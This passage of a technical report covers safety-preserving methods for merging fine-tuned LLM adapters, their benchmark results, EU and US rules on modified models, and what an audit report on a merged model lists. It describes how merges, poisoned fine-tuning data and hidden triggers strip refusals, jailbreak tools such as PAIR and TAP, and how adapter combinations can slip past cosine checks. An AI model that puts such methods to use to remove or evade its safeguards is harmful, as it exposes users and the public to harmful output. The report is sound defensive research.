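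Roy and colleagues merged safety-trained models with specialist models in five model families. They report better safety scores, lower toxicity and fewer drops below the minimum than with TIES or SafeMERGE, and say the merged models matched or beat the best specialist on reasoning and helpfulness. They give these results as relative gains, so they can't be included in the table above.

Part of the evidence is also circular. The safety score $A$ is the Alignment Quality Index, which measures how well the model's internal representations of safe and unsafe prompts separate into clusters. AlignMerge optimizes this index, so a high value mostly confirms that the optimization worked. A model can also separate harmful prompts from safe ones and still answer them. The toxicity scores and the ratings from a language-model judge are more independent evidence.

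The comparison with MergeAlign is also hard to interpret. Roy and colleagues attribute the name to Hammoud and colleagues and describe a merge guided by synthetic safety data rather than the two-update sum discussed earlier. AlignMerge offers no guarantee either, because its minimum is a soft limit that the search can cross if the specialist models' influence is strong enough.

LED-Merging also protects chosen parameters, but with a selection rule instead of a penalty formula. It finds the neurons that matter most to each model, ranks them across the models, and keeps conflicting updates from changing the same ones.

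### Merging a user's adapter with a safety adapter

Companies that fine-tune models on customers' data face a harder version of the problem, because some of that data may be harmful. Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, handle it with two prepared adapters and a special merge:

1. Before any customer arrives, the company trains a "buffer" adapter that makes the model comply with harmful requests. It then trains a safety adapter that restores refusals while the buffer adapter is attached.
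2. The company attaches the buffer adapter, freezes it, and trains the customer's adapter on the customer's data. The model already complies with harmful requests, so harmful examples in the data have little left to teach it.
3. The company removes the buffer adapter.
4. A QR decomposition, a standard way to find perpendicular directions that span a matrix, gives the output directions $Q$ that the customer's adapter uses. The company removes a share $\alpha$ of the safety adapter's update in those directions.
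5. It averages the two updates and adds the result to the original safety-trained model.

$$\tilde W_R = (I - \alpha\,QQ^\top)\,W_R, \qquad W_{\text{final}} = W_{\text{base}} + \tfrac12\big(W_U + \tilde W_R\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the customer's update and $W_R$ is the safety update. Suppose the customer's update is (2, 0), so $Q$ is the direction (1, 0), and the safety update is (3, 4). With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value Ham and colleagues use, the safety update becomes (2.7, 4), and the merged update is (2.35, 2). The correction is mild because it removes only a tenth of the overlap. The averaging also halves the customer's update, as blending with $\lambda = 0.5$ would.

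Ham and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 1,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest math problems. They used a classifier to evaluate the model's answers to harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset.

| Method | Harmful-response rate | Math score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.2% | 62.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.2% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then Safe LoRA | 26.0% | 72.8% |
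| Ordinary fine-tuning, plain average with safety adapter | 9.6% | 67.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, QR merge with safety adapter | 21.8% | 56.6% |
| Buffered fine-tuning, no safety adapter | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| Buffered fine-tuning, plain average with safety adapter | 4.7% | 74.0% |
| Buffered fine-tuning, QR merge with safety adapter | 8.4% | 77.5% |

The complete method beat Safe LoRA by a wide margin on both safety and math, but most of the improvement came from the buffered training. Adding the QR step to buffered training raised the harmful-response rate from 4.7% to 8.4% and the math score by 3.5 points. On a test of 1,000 problems, a gain of that size is only modest evidence of better math ability. In a separate comparison, TIES had a harmful-response rate of 7.9% and a math score of 74.8%, so the choice of merging recipe depended on whether one preferred a few points of safety or a few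 points of math skill.

Someone who merges finished adapters from the internet can't go back and buffer their training, so the relevant rows are those on ordinary fine-tuning. There, the QR merge did worse than a plain average on both measures. Ham and colleagues explain that harmful changes, once part of the customer's adapter, lie within the directions that the QR step protects. When the data contained no harmful examples, the QR merge worked well without buffering, cutting the harmful-response rate from 32.6% to 8.5% and raising the math score from 71.3% to 75.5%. The method is therefore a reasonable choice for an adapter known to be clean, but someone merging strangers' adapters doesn't know whether they are.

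Ham and colleagues tested resistance to attack more thoroughly than the other teams. They used prompts from PAIR and TAP, two programs that rewrite a harmful request until the model complies. With their method, the harmful-response rate was 27.0% for PAIR and 20.0% for TAP, compared with 68.4% and 53.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the harmful training examples contained a hidden trigger, the rate was 8.8% instead of 73.9%.

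### Why the figures from different papers don't line up

Three of these studies test Safe LoRA, and their results differ. On Llama 2, Hsu and colleagues found that 8.8% of harmful requests got no refusal phrase in their mixed-data test, while Djuhera and colleagues measured a rate of 10.2% after math fine-tuning. On Llama 3, Ham and colleagues measured 26.0%. The training data was partly harmful in the Hsu and Ham studies and entirely harmless in Djuhera's. The requests and judges also differed, so only figures within one table can be compared directly.

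Each team also concludes that its own method gives the best overall balance. This isn't necessarily bias, since people publish methods that beat the alternatives they tried, but they may have tuned the rival methods less carefully. Safe LoRA did worse when other teams tested it, which is a reason to somewhat discount the results each team reports for its own method.

### What if the reference isn't safe?

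All of these methods depend on something that the person merging already trusts. Blending and Safe LoRA use the safety-trained version of the model as a reference, and their results can't be expected to be much safer than it is. Djuhera and colleagues warn against assuming that every instruction-tuned model is safe, and they name Mistral, whose refusals Ma and colleagues also found weak. Their alternative, a separate safety adapter, requires trusting the safety data and whoever trained the adapter instead. A hidden trigger in the reference would be merged in along with its refusals.

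Ham and colleagues' method also creates a new hazard because the company has to keep an adapter whose only purpose is to make the model comply. They recommend strict access controls.

### Is safety a direction?

Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE treat safety as a set of directions in the weights, which they get by subtracting an untuned model from a safety-trained one. Hsu and colleagues supported this approach by also computing the directions with a model whose refusals they had trained away in place of the untuned one. The harmfulness scores after projection were almost the same.

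But $V$ contains everything that changed between the two models, including how to follow instructions and hold a conversation. An experiment by Ham and colleagues suggests that Safe LoRA is usable because of this mixture. They projected a customer's adapter onto the directions of their safety adapter, which had learned little besides refusing. By their measure, only about 0.001% of the customer's update remained along its original direction, and the math score was 63.3%, close to the original model's 62.8%. If $V$ were purely about safety, Safe LoRA would probably erase task skills in the same way. A low cosine may therefore mean that an update differs from ordinary assistant behavior, as many harmless specialist adapters do.

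A missing control would help settle this. It would replace $V$ with a random matrix of the same shape and singular values and test whether refusals recover just as well. If they did, the benefit would come from shrinking the update rather than from safety information in $V$. This is plausible because, in Farn and colleagues' results, shrinking alone cut the harmful-response rate of the medical fine-tune from 38.9% to 4.1%.

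The safety adapters have a related problem, because they learn from harmful requests paired with refusals. When Ham and colleagues trained theirs only on such pairs, the model began to refuse everything, and they had to add ordinary requests with helpful answers. A direction that makes a model refuse evidently does not enable it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Citing earlier work, Roy and colleagues describe the effect of safety training on the weights as a "minimalist refusal filter" that unusual inputs can bypass. A method that restores this filter would also restore its gaps.

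### Behaviors other than refusal

Most of the tests count harmful answers and measure task performance, and some also include general benchmarks. Djuhera and colleagues found that none of the defenses lowered scores much on IFEval (instruction following) or MMLU (general knowledge). Neither benchmark includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, so neither would show whether a model refuses too readily.

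The researchers mostly measured refusals, and the main exception is the toxicity scores in Roy and colleagues' study. None of them measured whether a method preserves graded judgments, such as the harm grading that Choudhary and colleagues saw disappear, and pushing a model toward refusal might make that loss worse. Song and Zheng say that merging medical models without losing factual accuracy or a sense of when to be uncertain is an open challenge. They also cite work in which an attacker used a merge to extract personal information from a safety-trained model, which a refusal test wouldn't necessarily detect.

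### Several adapters at once

Farn and colleagues came closest to merging many components when they used the Model Stock method to combine three fine-tunes with the original model. But all three fine-tunes had learned the same task from the same data and differed only in the random seed. Roy and colleagues also merged several components, combining a safety-trained model with specialists. Their result would be very informative about strangers' uploads only if each component were trustworthy.

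Several adapters can each pass the cosine test while their sum fails it. In the earlier example with $V = (3, 4)$ and a threshold of 0.6, the update (1.4, 0.2) has a cosine of 0.71 and the update (0.26, −1.32) has 0.67, so the test leaves both unchanged. Their sum, (1.66, −1.12), has a cosine of only 0.05 because the parts along the safety direction nearly cancel and the parts across it add up. The test should therefore run on the combined update after all the coefficients are final, and again whenever someone adds an adapter.

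It is unclear whether even that would stop a pair like Ding's, since correcting the combined update might disrupt the joint effect or leave it intact. A designer who knows the method could also plan around it, for example by keeping the cosine above the usual thresholds. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the openness of their method may help attackers get past it.

### What the common tools offer

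Farn and colleagues' blend, a weighted average of a fine-tuned model and its safety-trained base model, needs no new software because it is the most basic merge in mergekit. RESTA is nearly as easy. Djuhera and colleagues reproduced it with PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, by flipping the sign of the harmful adapter's weights and merging as usual.

Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE are available as separate code from their developers. Their correction step takes little computation, and SafeMERGE runs without a graphics card. SafeMERGE blends by ordinary averaging, which did as well as DARE and was more reliable than TIES. The QR merge takes about 15 seconds per adapter, but the company must first train the two prepared adapters, which takes about half an hour. AlignMerge requires more computation, because estimating Fisher information means running the model on sample data and computing how its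 outputs change with the weights.

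## Who answers for a merged model, and what should its audit report state?

Few laws make the person who merged a model answer for the result. The EU has the most detailed rules on modified models, but its main test is how much computing a change took, and merging takes almost none. In practice, responsibility mostly falls on whoever deploys the merged model, who needs an audit report that identifies exactly which model the auditor tested.

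### The EU's test for modified models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops a broadly capable model and supplies it in the EU under their own name. Providers must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify when someone who changes another company's model becomes a provider.

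The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. A modifier becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The guidelines treat it as a sign of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If modifiers don't know the original figure and can't estimate it, they use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, for ordinary models and a third of $10^{25}$ for models with systemic risk.

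The guidelines date from 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for guidelines with the same threshold, which looks like an error rather than a revision. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

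### Why merges stay below the threshold

For some dense large language models (ones that use all their weights on every token), the Commission approximates training compute as

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 8 billion × 10 million, or $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The fixed threshold is about 70,000 times higher. To reach it, a modifier would have to train on about 700 billion tokens.

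Averaging two such models takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or about 24 billion operations, which is half of what the formula gives for training on a single token.

| Step, for models with 8 billion weights | Operations |
|---|---|
| Averaging two models | $2.4 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Training on one token | $4.8 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Fine-tuning one parent on 10 million tokens | $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ |
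| Fine-tuning ten parents | $4.8 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Fixed threshold | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| A third of Llama 3.1 8B's training compute | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ |

The last row uses Meta's statement that it pretrained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. A modifier can estimate the original compute from that number, so the fixed threshold doesn't apply to Llama 3.1, and the threshold that does apply is seven times higher.

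The Commission's rules for counting compute cover merging. If a developer combines weights, the compute spent on training them counts toward the total that decides whether a model has systemic risk. Suppose a laboratory pretrains a model with $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, makes three copies and trains each one further with $10^{24}$. Each copy totals $9 \times 10^{24}$, below the systemic-risk threshold of $10^{25}$. If the shared pretraining counts once, a merge of all three totals $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ and crosses the threshold. This matters only to developers working near that scale.

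According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), an earlier draft from April 2025 set a lower threshold for modifiers, about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and no publicly available model met even that. Merges would also have fallen below it.

### Could "significant change" still catch a merge?

Someone who merges models could in principle become the provider of the result even below the one-third compute threshold, because that figure is only indicative and the European Commission promises to assess each case. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also reads the guidelines as leaving room for other criteria. But the Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and names the one-third test as the circumstance.

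The wording poorly fits the failures in this report. A merge can make a model comply with harmful requests without changing its generality or capabilities. Systemic risk is defined by the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a small model can't have it, however readily it complies. Ding's style and math adapters don't seem to meet any of the three criteria, although together they undid most of a model's refusals. The test makes more sense when someone merges a model that already has systemic risk, because losing refusals could plausibly make that risk much worse.

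Even a merge that did count would carry only light duties. Outside the systemic-risk class, a modifier has to document only the modification and the new data used for it. Merging uses no new data, though the fine-tuning of the parent models did. If the person who made the merge releases it under a free and open-source license, the documentation duties no longer apply. The copyright policy and the training-data summary are still required, but neither involves testing whether the model refuses any requests.

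### Who answers below the threshold

Orrick points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settles who is responsible for a modification too small to create a new provider. It tentatively suggests that the original provider is responsible, even though someone else made the change. But if someone releases the modified model under their own name, that person would be responsible.

Neither half of this works well for public merges. Under the first, Alibaba would have to maintain documentation for more than 150,000 derivatives of its Qwen models, although the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything. Under the second, nearly every uploader would become a provider, because models on Hugging Face appear under the uploader's account name, and the Commission's "significant change" test would be pointless. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* takes the simpler view that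 a company that modifies a model slightly and builds a product on it is responsible for the product but takes on no duties for the model.

Under the guidelines, a model's provider is the developer who uploaded it, not the site that hosts it. A hobbyist may not count as a provider, since the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", though free models can qualify.

The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so claims for damage fall under other laws. The EU's Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes anyone who substantially modifies a product liable as its manufacturer. It applies to products sold from December 2026 and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells a service built on its own merge therefore has more reason to worry about this directive than about the compute threshold.

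### High-risk systems

The AI Act also regulates AI systems, which are models together with whatever makes them usable, such as an interface. Systems used for purposes such as hiring or education can count as high-risk, and providers of high-risk systems have to assess them before putting them on the market. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), another organization can become the provider of such a system by putting its own brand on it, using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, or making a "substantial modification".

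*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Act's definition of the last of these. It is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition does not depend on compute. If a contractor merged a creative-writing adapter into the model behind an exam-grading system, and the grades became less accurate as a result, the merge could well qualify.

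Changes planned for in the original assessment don't count, so a provider could assess a fixed list of adapter combinations at the start and switch between them later. The list would then have a legal use as well as a technical one.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would classify several AI systems that jointly influence a decision as one system, so that nobody avoids the rules by splitting a system up. The draft is about separate systems, but the same reasoning would suit a service that routes requests among adapters.

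According to Mayer Brown, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Systems already in service by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterward, and a later merge might count as such a change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) reports that the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, was still writing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

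### US state laws and model licenses

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, seem unlikely to cover the merges that hobbyists publish. SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other material modifications that the developer makes to an earlier model. The RAISE Act also sets its threshold at $10^{26}$. Even if a court counted all of Llama 3.1 8B's pretraining toward a merge of its fine-tunes, the total would be about 1/140 of that threshold.

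Licenses mostly shift responsibility to the user. Apache 2.0, which covers many Qwen and Mistral models, offers no warranty and requires anyone who redistributes changed files to mark them as changed. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 lets users own their modifications, leaves them to judge whether redistribution is appropriate, and bans a list of harmful uses. Neither license requires users to disclose a merge recipe or run a new safety test.

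Orrick suggests that providers write stronger terms into their contracts, such as a duty to report modifications, a right to audit them, and compensation for any fines the modifications cause. Two companies can agree to such terms, but they are hard to enforce against people who download a public file. They might also disqualify the provider from the open-source exemptions, which require a license that lets anyone modify and share the model freely. The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on uses that threaten public safety.

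### Should hobbyists be left alone?

The Commission says its high threshold supports innovation by letting most developers build on existing models without much regulation. Other arguments support it too. A compute test is easy to check, most public uploads get hardly any downloads, and a person merging models on a laptop can't run a serious safety evaluation. Someone who wants a model without refusals can already download one. Requiring documentation for every merge would therefore create a lot of paperwork and probably do little for safety.

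The argument against the test is that it measures how much compute a modification uses, when the concern is how much the modification changes the model. The Commission expects a large amount of compute to bring a significant change, and it observes that modifications "typically involve training the model on some amount of additional data". But merging can change a model significantly with little compute, because it reuses training that others have already done.

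Pacchiardi and colleagues, whose study the Commission's research center published, propose measuring the change in behavior directly. They would score the original and the modified model on several broad capabilities and add up the differences:

$$d = \sum_i \lvert C_{\text{original},i} - C_{\text{modified},i} \rvert$$

If $d$ exceeds a threshold, the modified model counts as new. They leave the choice of threshold to policymakers.

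A sum over capabilities alone would still miss lost refusals. When Ma and colleagues edited a Qwen model to weaken its refusals, its math score fell by 1 point and its harmful-response rate rose by 44. The sum $d$ is 1 if math is the only entry and 45 if the harmful-response rate is included. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave the extension to tendencies for later work. Their examples of changes that affect behavior include fine-tuning, pruning and quantization but not merging, though they don't claim the list is complete.

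Their other measure, CAPA, compares two models question by question and corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree about 65% of the time even if otherwise unrelated. If they actually agree on 90%, the score is (0.90 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.71, where 1 means full agreement. CAPA detects narrow changes better, but its result depends heavily on the questions.

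Requiring a behavioral test for every uploaded merge would be a heavy burden. It would be fairer to ask people who publish merges only for the recipe, which a hobbyist can post in a minute, and to expect testing from those who offer merged models to the public, since a company with customers can afford it. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* suggests that the AI Office is open to part of this, since the Office's newer guidance ties responsibility to operational control over the resulting system as well as to the degree of modification.

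### What an audit report must identify

Whoever is responsible, the report must let a reader decide whether the model in front of them is the one the auditor tested. For a merged model, the hash of the finished weights is enough for that, and the recipe explains where the weights came from. A stack has no finished file, so the hashes of its parts and their coefficients together are the identity. A complete report lists:

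- **Base model and adapters:** a hash for every file, including each adapter's configuration file, which sets the scaling factor $\alpha$. The files that define the chat format matter too, because they affect refusals.
- **Coefficients:** the exact numbers, and any settings that vary by layer.
- **Method and software version:** "TIES" alone can describe several different formulas.
- **Random seed:** needed for DARE and any other method that drops changes at random.
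- **Numerical precision:** the format used for the merge and the format in which the model runs.
- **Permitted combinations:** every configuration that may answer a request, each with its own results.
- **Test conditions:** the requests, system prompt, sampling settings and judge, plus the saved answers.

Merging an adapter and stacking it are mathematically equivalent, but the two can behave slightly differently because rounding can erase small changes to merged weights. Many language models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can represent only certain values. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart. Suppose that an adapter raises a weight of that size by 0.0005 and enters a merge with a coefficient of 0.1. The change is then 0.00005, less than half the gap, so rounding restores the original weight. In a stack, the adapter stays separate, so the same change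 would still have an effect.

Saving identical weights in a different file layout changes the file hash, so an audit tied to that hash would needlessly stop applying. An auditor can avoid this by also hashing the numbers in each weight matrix.

### When the report lapses

| Event | What lapses |
|---|---|
| Any base-model or adapter file changes | Every combination that uses the file |
| A coefficient or scaling factor changes | Every combination that uses the old value |
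| Someone repeats the merge with other software, another seed or another precision | All results, unless the new weights are identical |
| Someone quantizes the merged model | All behavior tests |
| The operator adds an adapter | Nothing for existing fixed combinations, but all results for a router that can choose it |
| The system prompt, chat format or safety filter changes | Tests that depended on it |
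| Someone finds a hidden trigger or other defect in a component | Every combination that contains it |
| The judge turns out to be unreliable | The rates, until someone rescores the saved answers |
| The expiry date passes | Everything |

An audit report needs an expiry date because people keep finding new ways around refusals, even though the model's weights don't change. A year is an arbitrary but reasonable limit, and it could be shorter for a service that attracts determined misuse.

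### A sample report

In this invented example, a company merges two adapters into a chat model to make a homework assistant. It also wants to apply a third adapter, for Spanish, on top of the merged model. The company requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the harmful-response rate to be below 5%. The hashes are shortened.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, safety-trained, hash 4f1c… |
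| Merged adapters | Math (hash 9a07…, rank 16, $\alpha$ = 32) and writing (hash e25b…, rank 8, $\alpha$ = 8) |
| Separate adapter | Spanish (hash 61d4…, rank 16, $\alpha$ = 16), coefficient 1 |
| Base model named in adapter files | Matches for all three |
| Merging method | DARE with $p$ = 0.5, then added with coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Software, seed and precision | mergekit commit 7be2…, seed 42, bfloat16 for both merging and serving |
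| Merged weights | Hash c83a…, and a rebuild from the recipe matched |
| Test conditions | 400 harmful requests, fixed system prompt, most likely token each time, judge version and saved answers on file |
| Components tested alone | Base model complied with 5 of 400, with math adapter 7, with writing adapter 6 |
| Merged model | Complied with 6 of 400 (1.5%, interval 0.6–3.2%) |
| Merged model with Spanish adapter | Complied with 14 of 400 (3.5%, interval 1.9–5.8%) |
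| Permitted combinations | Merged model alone |
| Hidden triggers | 200 probe phrases, nothing found; other triggers remain possible |
| Not tested | Long conversations and attempts to get around refusals |
| Compute used for modification | About $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, against a threshold of $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Responsible party | The company that runs the assistant |
| Valid until | 30 September 2027, or the first event in the lapse table |

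The compute entry is there because CMS advises modifiers to record why they fall below the threshold. The entry assumes 10 million training tokens per adapter.

The report rejects the Spanish adapter even though the measured rate of 3.5% is under the limit, because a test of 400 requests can't rule out a true rate as high as 5.8%. If the rate were still 3.5% after 1,000 requests, the upper end of the interval would be about 4.8%, and the company could add the combination to its permitted list.
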